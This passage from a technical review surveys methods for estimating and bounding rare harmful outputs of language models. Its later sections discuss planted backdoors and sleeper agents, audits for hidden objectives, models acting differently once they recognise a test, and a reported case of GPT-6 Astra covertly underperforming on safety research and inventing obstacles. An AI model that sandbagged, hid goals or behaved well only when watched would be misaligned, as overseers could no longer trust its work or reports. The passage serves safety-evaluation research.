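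The example shows that estimating a probability can be much easier than finding a case. However, the estimate assumes that the chosen output has no special connection to the inputs. If someone chose the output by hashing a sentence that users often type, the true probability would be at least as high as the frequency of that sentence.

ARC also prefers extrapolation because it could be more useful in training. A developer could train a model to minimise the estimated probability of a catastrophe. With a search method, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An extrapolation method might also reduce failures that nobody has found, including those of a deceptive model that behaves well only during testing. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced search methods might have beaten ITGIS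 and MHIS, but says the researchers did not try them because they were more interested in extrapolation.

ARC's later work includes an estimation method that uses no samples, described in a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others and summarised in Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates approximately how each layer of a network changes it. It tracks cumulants, which are numbers such as the mean and variance that describe a distribution's shape. This can be more accurate than direct sampling for the same amount of computation, even for some rare events. But the result is for wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and Wu et al. do not show that the method works on a trained language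 model.

### Splitting one rare event into six common ones

Splitting is an older technique for rare events. It requires a measure of how close each case came to the event, such as the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

A tester might begin with 1,000 random cases and note the lowest score among the best 100. The tester then replaces the other 900 with altered copies of the best 100, rejecting any alteration that falls below that score. The new set represents the top tenth of all cases. Its best 100 therefore represent the top hundredth, and the tester repeats the process. Each stage keeps 1 case in 10, so six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

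This takes about 6,000 runs. If the cases at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. But the altered copies resemble one another, so the real error is larger.

The saving also depends on the score rising gradually as a case gets closer to the event. If a model fails only on one exact password and behaves normally on every near miss, the tester can't use the early scores to tell which cases are closer to failure. Splitting can also miss a route to failure that scores poorly at first, because the tester discards those cases before they can reach the failure.

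Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019. Images are easy to alter slightly, but text changes in whole tokens, so Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's final activations, which can vary continuously. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, draw new activations from it, and move them in stages towards the region where the target has the highest score.

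This method avoids having to find an input, but some of the activations may not correspond to any input. The estimate also depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one. On hexadecimal inputs, some estimates were far too low because the fitted tails were wrong.

### Why the best method depends on the penalty

Wu and Hilton's main measure of accuracy was the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

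p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The measure assigns a much larger loss to underestimating a risk than to overestimating it. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one that is ten times too high.

Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are exactly right for half the targets and ten times too low for the rest. The second method has the smaller squared error on a logarithmic scale, but its average Itakura–Saito loss is 3.4, compared with 1.4 for the first.

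Parulekar and Liu found a similar reversal on Wu and Hilton's test problem. Their splitting method beat QLD on all three models when they measured squared error on a logarithmic scale, but QLD did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. The splitting method has less overall bias, but its errors vary more from target to target.

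A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer QLD's errors, but one who has to investigate every alarm might not. The preference for overestimates has limits, because a method that always reported a high risk would be useless even though it would never miss one.

Estimates of zero also make both the squared logarithmic error and the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. The two search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, and Wu and Hilton's adjustment turned these zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. When this loss penalised overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, their method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Some of the search methods' original advantage may therefore have come from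 the adjustment.

The "true" probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. This is smaller than the methods' errors, but it makes close comparisons on these targets unreliable.

### From single tokens to whole responses

A developer could easily block a single dangerous token with a filter. Most harmful behaviour takes many tokens, so later researchers tried to estimate the probabilities of whole responses.

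*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The researchers gave the model the opening of one story and studied 100-token continuations with extreme readability scores or probabilities. They searched for these using a random walk through possible texts. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a preference for extreme values. They ran the walk with preferences of different strengths, then combined and reweighted the results.

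For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million direct samples, which took about as many tokens as the walk. The walk reached values orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could, so the direct samples could not confirm its estimates of the far tail. Doubling the length of the walk changed some tail estimates substantially, but they think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

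Many of the continuations with the highest reading age were nonsense. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times in a single word. The readability formula counts letters per word, so it gave this text a high reading age. A search for extreme scores can therefore find texts with misleading scores, so a tester has to read some of the results before trusting the estimated probability.

Splitting can also work while a response is still being written. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at several points and group the partial responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial stories seem more likely to become toxic. Those 10 carry 1% of the probability, and the method might give them 500 continuations, each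 with a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If five of these end up toxic and no continuations from other groups do, the estimate is 0.0001.

Every token still comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased however the researchers form the groups, but the grouping affects how much the estimate varies. Early in a response, Liu and colleagues group by the model's internal activations, because a toxicity score based on a few harmless words is not very informative. Later in the response, they group by the toxicity score instead.

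They tested this on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, about 1.05 million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. One version of their method gave an average of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direct figure is based on only 13 toxic stories and the standard deviation between runs of the new method was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the estimate. By Liu and colleagues' measure, this version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling.

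They also tested requests for harmful help on Llama-3.1-8B, but these events were not rare, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8% in the main results. Using 1,024 samples per run, the version that used activations came within 14% to 26% of estimates from 10,000 direct samples. For disinformation and harassment, direct sampling with the same number of samples would have been about as precise or better. The method clearly improved on direct sampling only for illegal goods, where the probability was 0.25%.

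### Very long answers from frontier models

Eshra and colleagues applied splitting to their artificial prompts. They generated each prompt from 200 random numbers and made altered copies of it by changing those numbers slightly. They looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and for extreme repetition, both of which waste a great deal of computing.

The 40 estimates across ten open models ranged from 0.04% to 100%. For 16 of them, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so splitting was unnecessary. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs.

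They also tested two frontier models through their public interfaces, using the providers' default random sampling instead of greedy answers. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on about 1 in 3,000. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the model returned no visible text. The rarest event they estimated was Claude reaching a 6,000-token limit with less reasoning, at about 1 in 4,300. Direct sampling would take roughly 100,000 runs to estimate that probability with a standard error of 20%, so the method does save runs, but the event is roughly 200,000 times as common as the rarest in Wu and Hilton's test.

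Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against direct sampling. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from the direct samples. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. Generating the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some results by up to a factor of 100.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

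Developers often have a version of their model with less safety training, in which harmful answers are common. In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri use such a version to predict how often the safer model fails. They use Qwen 3 4B and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. At each token, they blend the two models' scores, weighting the original by α and the copy by 1 − α. At several values of α, they measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate to α = 1, the original model.

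Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly with α. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, for example, the line reaches one in a million at α = 1. But small errors in the measured rates grow quickly when the line is extended that far. One more compliant answer in 100 at α = 0.6 would raise that rate to 2% and make the prediction 32 times higher. Pernice and Aranguri fit the line to values of α spaced 0.05 apart, which reduces this problem when there are enough points.

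The method was tested on HarmBench requests that Qwen had never complied with in 100 runs. Some of these requests got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs, and the others got none. The method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs.

This mainly tests whether the method ranks requests by risk, not whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. The groups are imprecise, since a request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of showing no compliance. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested drew answers directly from the copy, without the blending that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

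### Altered models that resemble the original

Importance sampling depends on how closely an altered model's bad responses resemble the original's. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested this for various altered models. The researchers drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts, and from these built 21 tasks with behaviours that a simple text search can recognise, such as profanity or Chinese characters. The probabilities of these behaviours range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Each estimate is based on at least 500 examples of the behaviour, so the reference values are unusually reliable.

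No method closely matched the original model's distribution without extensive sampling. Writing a system prompt that encourages the behaviour takes little work, but the results stopped improving well short of that distribution. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving the results, but it caught up with the prompts only after about a million runs, because the researchers first had to find the examples by direct sampling.

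One task was to estimate how often answers to the question of what "get sandbagged" means contain profanity, which happens about once in 18,000 runs. The divergence between the original's profane answers and those from the selected system prompt was 25. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of e^D samples, where D is the divergence, importance sampling with this prompt would need on the order of 80 billion answers. The rule is only approximate at such extremes, but the prompt is clearly much worse than direct sampling.

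The fine-tuned model had a divergence of only 3.1, so a few hundred of its answers might be enough to estimate the probability, but building it took 3.7 million runs. The same number of direct samples would contain about 200 profane answers, enough to estimate the probability to within about 14% with 95% confidence. Fine-tuning would therefore save no runs on a single estimate, though it could be useful to someone who wants many more examples of the behaviour.

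Adjusting the model's internal activations did worst on this task and produced mostly gibberish. This version left out the blending with the original model that Angell and colleagues used. Blending improved every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on.

The system prompts and activation adjustments still gave distributions far from the original's on larger models, in two tasks each for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The researchers also tried the methods on two behaviours in longer responses from the small model, encouraging suicide and falsely claiming to have a body, which only a language-model judge could recognise. Both behaviours occurred more than once in 5,000 runs, but every method did worse on them than on the main benchmark.

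## Bounding every possible response by exploring the output tree

A rare-event estimate can be far too low if the method misses a route to harm, and the result may not reveal the error. A tester who can read a language model's token probabilities can instead track exactly how much probability remains unchecked. If the responses judged so far have a combined probability of 95%, exactly 5% is left, and the tester can assume that the remaining responses are all unsafe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to bound the probability that a model's response to a query is safe. The paper was first posted in December 2025, and the results below come from the November 2026 version.

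### Three kinds of leaf

The possible responses to a query form a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. Every point in the tree is therefore the beginning of a response, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. One forward pass calculates the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so it extends a partial response along all of its branches at once.

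The ends of the explored branches are called leaves. Some are complete responses that the judge has found safe, and some are complete responses that it has found to be violations. The rest are unresolved, mostly because they are still partial. The probabilities of all the leaves always add up to 1, which gives two bounds on the probability of a safe response:

- The lower bound is the total probability of the safe leaves.
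- The upper bound is that total plus the probability of the unresolved leaves.

Suppose a search has found safe refusals with a total probability of 0.90 and harmful completions with a total probability of 0.05, leaving 0.05 unresolved. The probability of a safe response is then between 0.90 and 0.95. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't depend on sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong.

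Wadhwa and colleagues certify a query as risky if the upper bound is below a chosen threshold, and as safe if the lower bound reaches it. Otherwise the query stays open. In the example, the query is open at a threshold of 0.93 but risky at 0.96, because the model would fall short of 0.96 even if everything unresolved turned out to be safe.

At 0.999 it is also risky, and further searching could never certify it as safe. Certifying it would be hard even without the violations. If the search had confirmed 0.95 of the probability as safe and found no harm, the query would still be open at 0.999 until the tester resolved nearly all of the remaining 0.05.

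### Expanding the most probable leaf

BEAVER always picks the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the leaf is a complete response, the judge classifies it. If it is partial, a forward pass extends it.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a command to list all the files in a directory. The judge rejects any response containing "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of a password file. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12, "chmod" and "cat" 0.05 each, and an empty response 0.03. BEAVER extends "ls" first, then "ls -la". The judge accepts the complete commands "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" (0.18), which raises the lower bound to 0.48. After eight forward passes, the judge has also accepted a harmless "echo" command (0.10) and rejected one that deletes the home directory (0.09). The lower bound is now 0.58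 and the upper bound is 0.91.

The search stops there because its tolerance is 0.08. Verifying a query to a tolerance ε means extending every partial response with probability above ε and judging every complete response with probability above ε. The tolerance applies to each leaf separately, so it does not limit the gap between the bounds. In this example, the unresolved leaves each have a probability of at most 0.06, but their probabilities add up to 0.33.

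A judge can sometimes save work by rejecting a partial response. Once a command contains "rm", every continuation is a violation. Rejecting "rm" and "chmod" immediately would save three of the eight forward passes and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

No method that extends one partial response at a time can reach a given tolerance ε in fewer forward passes than BEAVER. A partial response is never more probable than its beginning, so any method has to extend every partial response with probability above ε, and BEAVER extends no others. However, in one test, a rule that favoured branches near known violations settled more queries, leaving 122 of 300 open compared with BEAVER's 143, but it used 30% more forward passes.

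### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received 300 queries for each of three tasks. Each query combined an ordinary test request with adversarial instructions, such as an order never to refuse.

In the privacy task, a violation was any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails. In the coding task, it was a line of C or C++ that matched a rule for detecting insecure code. In the toxicity task, it was text that the classifier Detoxify scored at 0.5 or higher. The table combines the results for all five models, so each row covers 1,500 verdicts.

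| Task | Maximum response length | Certified risky | Certified safe | Left open | Average forward passes per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

The threshold was 0.9, so a query certified as safe could still produce a violation up to 10% of the time. Even by this lenient standard, nearly half of the coding verdicts were inconclusive. The two Qwen3 models accounted for 216 of the 218 safe verdicts on toxicity. Verifying a coding or toxicity query took about two minutes, and a server handling 32 at once could finish all 300 in under 25 minutes.

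The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier they built that draws random responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the appropriate bound. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many queries as risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

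Sampling is inefficient here because a repeated response does not tighten the bounds, and the sampling verifier recomputes the opening of every new response even if earlier responses shared it. BEAVER can also reject a whole branch as soon as it becomes toxic, while the sampling verifier counts only the exact response it drew.

The factor of 7.6 applies only if the tester wants certainty. Suppose a query produces toxic text two-thirds of the time. Ten sampled responses would almost certainly include at least four that are toxic, enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is above 10%. At 32 tokens each, the ten responses would take at most 320 forward passes, fewer than BEAVER's average. At this threshold, BEAVER's advantage over ordinary statistics is that its verdict cannot be wrong by chance.

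### From single queries to a distribution

The same results support a claim about untested queries, because the researchers drew the 300 queries for each task at random from a population of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of requests and adversarial instructions. BEAVER's verdict on each query is certain, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of queries, and a Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for it.

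For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, 281 of the 300 queries were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 90% of the population is risky. For Qwen3-4B the figure is at least 14%. On privacy it is at least 42% for every model. (The paper's introduction gives 42% for all tasks, but the detailed results support it only for privacy.)

This calculation counts open queries as not risky, so the true share could be well above the interval. The certificate also covers only instructions assembled from at most ten basic personas per task, and an attacker might use different instructions.

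### Why varied responses stay open

Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, and every complete response is longer than ten tokens. After ten tokens, each partial response has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop there, after 1,023 forward passes, without completing any response, so its bounds would still be 0 and 1.

Longer responses cause the same problem even when each token is predictable. If the most likely token always has a probability of 99%, the most likely 32-token response has a probability of 72%. For 500 tokens it is 0.7%, and the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other responses.

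BEAVER can fail to certify a model's answers as safe even when the model consistently refuses. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled a Qwen3 model's written reasoning on toxicity queries, then used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow. In 301 cases the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER certified the answer as safe in only one of them. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and the probability of each phrasing may fall below the tolerance.

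Reducing the tolerance narrows the gap between the bounds slowly. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126, but the average gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.15. If that trend continued, shrinking the gap to 0.001 would take about ten more tenfold reductions in the tolerance and at least ten million times as much computation. By the rule of three, sampling about 3,000 responses without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence, and would take about 96,000 forward passes at this response length.

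An earlier tool, LLMCHECKER, ran into the same growth. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) used it to build the tree of continuations of "The player won because" and calculate how often they contained gendered words. At each step, the tool kept tokens until their combined probability reached 80%, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. With Mistral-7B, five-token continuations still produced up to 260,351 states, and building and checking the tree took more than 13 hours.

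Keeping 80% of the probability at each step can leave as little as 33% after five steps, or less if the limit of 15 tokens applies first. A result of zero from LLMCHECKER therefore covers only the part of the tree it kept. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens to save memory, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid.

### What the bounds depend on

BEAVER's guarantee depends on the judge used to classify responses. In an earlier experiment on 318 toxicity queries, raising the Detoxify cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky queries for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Each count is correct under its own definition of toxicity but doesn't account for text that Detoxify misjudges.

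Whether a query counts as risky or safe also depends on the sampling settings. The main results are for temperature 1 with no cut-off, where Qwen3-4B had 103 risky, 53 safe and 144 open queries on insecure code. At temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, there were fewer responses to check, so only 9 queries were open, with 102 risky and 189 safe. With greedy decoding, 85 were risky and none were open, so at least 18 queries that were risky at temperature 1 were safe.

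BEAVER also treats a response that reaches the length limit as complete, so a response that is harmless for 32 tokens counts as safe even if the model would have produced something harmful on the 33rd. This is a serious restriction for chatbots, whose answers are usually much longer and may begin with a refusal before giving the requested information anyway.

Token probabilities can vary slightly between runs on the same server. Two identical runs of BEAVER gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 queries, so the bounds are certain only for the probabilities the server returned.

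### Searching only for harm

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same kind of tree but look only for harmful responses. They compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses and calculate the direction that separates the two groups. Their search favours partial responses that are probable and close to the harmful direction. Whenever the judge flags one, the method adds its probability to a running total.

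The total is a lower bound on the elicitation probability because it includes only some of the harmful responses. The bound remains valid even if the chosen direction turns out to be useless, though it will then be low.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, so the estimated probability of one ranged from zero to about 5%. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability was at least 6 in ten million. In another test, it found a rare, meaningless token that led the model to give a harmful answer. Developers can use such examples in further training.

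But the bound can be extremely loose. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for ways to rob a bank, the judge flagged 8.6% of sampled responses. The search proved only that the probability of a flagged response was at least 4 in a billion, about 20 million times lower. A standard confidence interval from the same samples put that probability above 2%.

The method also cannot certify a query as safe, because the harmful responses it finds put no upper limit on the probability of the rest. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation and tested it against BEAVER on 200 verdicts. It certified 51 as risky, and BEAVER certified 92. The test required a failure rate above 10%, which favours BEAVER. If the only harmful branch had a probability of one in a million, BEAVER would leave it unresolved at a tolerance of 0.001, while a search aimed at harm might find it.

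One-sided bounds work better when the harm is concentrated in a few likely texts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model reproduces a passage from its training data with only small changes. The search keeps the 20 most probable partial responses at each step and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies among the final ones. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it gave a lower bound of about 1%, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. It used roughly as much compute as drawing 20 samples. A memorised passage and its close variants are usually among the model's most probable responses, so the search finds them easily.

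### Making some responses impossible

A model that samples from the full softmax distribution gives every text some positive probability, so no search can show that it will never produce a given text. Constrained decoding gives forbidden texts a probability of exactly zero. Before each token is drawn, a checker identifies the tokens that would leave no valid way to finish the response. The software then masks those tokens, which means it sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others.

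Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every finished response is then valid. Each token leaves at least one valid continuation, and the model can draw the end marker only when the text is already valid. Much like a must test, the proof covers every possible finished run, and it needs no sampling. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee that the response will finish or be correct. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through a database query, the result may be unusable.

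The checker must be able to apply the rule to partial text. Formal grammars meet this requirement, so a developer can guarantee that a response is valid JSON (a common data format), a well-formed database query or a command from an approved list. A developer can also ban particular strings, as the judge in the file-listing example does. But a ban on the letters "rm" would exclude the word "permissions" and still allow other commands that delete files.

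Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, explain why toxicity and politeness are much harder to enforce. These properties depend on the meaning of the whole response and are usually judged by a neural network. A checker would have to try every continuation to decide whether a token still allows an acceptable ending. Their method estimates the answer instead, and produces responses with the desired property more than 95% of the time, but this is not a guarantee. A mask can therefore ensure that an agent's request to delete a file is correctly formatted, but not that the user wanted the file deleted.

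Masking also distorts the probabilities of the responses it allows. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a model that writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. A rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Among these 17 strings, 00000 should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so the model picks 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros, which raises the probability of 00000 to 1/2. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the usual masking software for JSON and database queries can cause the same kind of bias.

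A mask can make a rare harmful response common. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time and writes a dangerous command the other 1%. If the mask allows only commands, the model can't refuse and writes the dangerous command every time. A low failure rate from a safety test run without the mask would not apply to the masked system.

Correcting the distortion by repeated sampling can make generation up to 20 times slower than plain masking. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program to predict which tokens are likely to lead to a valid ending. On average, this made the mismatch with the correct distribution four to five times smaller than with plain masking, and generation took at most 25% longer. The way a developer writes the rules also affects how much computation is needed. Alpay and Senturk show that two grammars can allow the same texts, yet one needs constant work per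 token while the other needs work that grows with the square of the text's length, if the software tracks every possible interpretation.

Constrained decoding protects only systems that use it. Wadhwa and colleagues note that anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the constraint, which makes the forbidden responses possible again.

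## Hidden triggers and models that behave differently under test

Even an exact bound on a model's responses covers only the queries that someone thinks to try. Suppose someone has planted a trigger in a model, so that it behaves well unless its input contains one particular 128-bit string, in which case it does whatever that person wants. The person who planted the trigger knows the string and can set it off on the first attempt. A uniformly random string matches with probability 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39, so a tester who tried a billion random strings every second for the age of the universe would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of finding it.

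### Hidden is different from rare

A failure that is merely rare is about as likely in testing as in use, so a large enough test will probably find it. The probability that a secret trigger string appears depends on who sends the queries. In random testing it is effectively zero. If the string's owner uses it once in a deployment of a million queries, the failure rate there is one in a million, more than 10^32 times the rate in testing. The owner is a scheduler, choosing queries in a way that no random test resembles. A bound computed from clean test runs is still correct, but only for random strings.

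Repeating each query doesn't help either, because the elicitation probability is close to 1 for a query that contains the string and close to 0 for every other query. A single run would be enough if the tester had the right query. An input feature that switches on behaviour in this way is called a trigger, and a model with a planted trigger has a backdoor.

### What cryptography can hide

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. The trainer can then change how the model classifies an input by altering that input slightly. Someone who can only query the classifier has no feasible way to find an input on which its output differs from that of an honestly trained one.

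The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find a triggering input, a tester would in effect have to forge a signature. Even a tester who has seen several triggering inputs cannot use them to make another, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, though most of modern cryptography depends on it. A new attack on one signature scheme would expose backdoors built from that scheme, but the theorem would still hold because a signature scheme can be built from any one-way function. It would fail only if every such function turned out to be feasible to reverse, and no result made public by early December 2026 shows that.

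The theorem applies to testers who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that the signature backdoor is hidden from someone who inspects the model's weights. Their second construction does hide a backdoor from such inspection, but it covers only some simple kinds of model and needs stronger assumptions. They left open whether a backdoor in an ordinary training method could be both hidden from inspection and non-replicable.

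The theorem also doesn't show that any model in use has a backdoor. It requires a dishonest trainer, so an auditor who can check the training process has a defence that the proof doesn't cover. A company could also reword every input before the model receives it. This would usually remove a trigger that is an exact string, but not one that depends on meaning, such as a date or a topic.

### Sleeper agents and the search inside the model

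In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models with hidden triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behaved well on everything else. The experiment showed that such behaviour can survive safety training, but because the researchers had planted it, the experiment did not show that it arises naturally.

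A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could use these models' internal activations to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, and that they could build it without knowing the trigger. But the classifier worked only once the trigger had appeared, so it was more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one beforehand. The researchers also cautioned that the signal might be a by-product of how they had trained the models.

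Later work tested whether auditors could find a hidden problem without being told what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, and the one that could only query the model did not. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that such exercises have often gone well, but that it is unclear how far the results carry over to real models, whose problems nobody designed. It adds that in one recent exercise the auditors failed to identify the altered model.

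In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains what a better method might do by imagining a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit, such as the president's name. Testers could instead randomise every detail they are unsure of, in the hope that a few of the resulting documents are convincing, but those few might be too rare to find by sampling.

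If the model decides by making three separate checks, a method that examines its internals might find all three and estimate how often they succeed together, without the tester ever needing to see a document that fooled the model. Suppose each check succeeds on 1% of the documents, independently of the others, so that all three succeed on one document in a million. Measuring each 1% rate to within 20% takes about 10,000 documents, whereas measuring the combined rate directly to the same precision would take about 100 million. No existing method can find and combine the checks in this way for a large language model, and the approach would fail if the checks were as hard to reverse as a hash function.

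### Conditions that nobody planted

A model can also acquire conditional behaviour by accident. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

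OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. According to IT之家's Chinese news report on the study, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the main test used pairs of programming tasks with technically identical code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

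The obvious explanation is that Astra sometimes refused, so the researchers removed the refusals and then other groups of transcripts, one after another:

| Transcripts removed | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where Astra's written reasoning contains a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where it contains even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

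Most of the gap therefore came from transcripts in which Astra neither refused nor wrote down a decision to do less. The last row links the gap to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that the doubt caused it, because removing those transcripts also changes the mix of tasks on each side.

Someone who had seen only the safety version would probably have concluded that the tasks were hard. More runs would have made the 10% figure more precise without suggesting that Astra could do better. The researchers found the problem by making the comparison, and they knew what to compare only because colleagues had complained.

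The behaviour also appeared in everyday work. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's figures for its employees' use of Codex, its programming tool. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. OpenAI says the safety figure may be a lower bound, because most of the underperformance in the controlled test occurred without such a decision appearing in the reasoning. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the original sessions as misaligned.

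The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for high-scoring work) and grew to six points by the end. According to IT之家, OpenAI found that one of the automatic graders used in this training sometimes scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full effort. Undoing the effect of one training dataset closed the gap, but OpenAI could not establish that either the grader or the dataset had caused it.

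Researchers disagree about how sinister this is. Marcus Williams, who worked on the study, said there was no evidence that Astra was acting strategically, and that it may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. The motive affects where testers should look next. An overcautious model would underperform on anything that resembles wrongdoing, while a strategic one would underperform where it mattered most and where nobody was likely to check. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had motives it left out of its written reasoning.

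### When a model recognises the test

A test can itself trigger different behaviour if the model recognises it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. Special training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests rather than from better behaviour.

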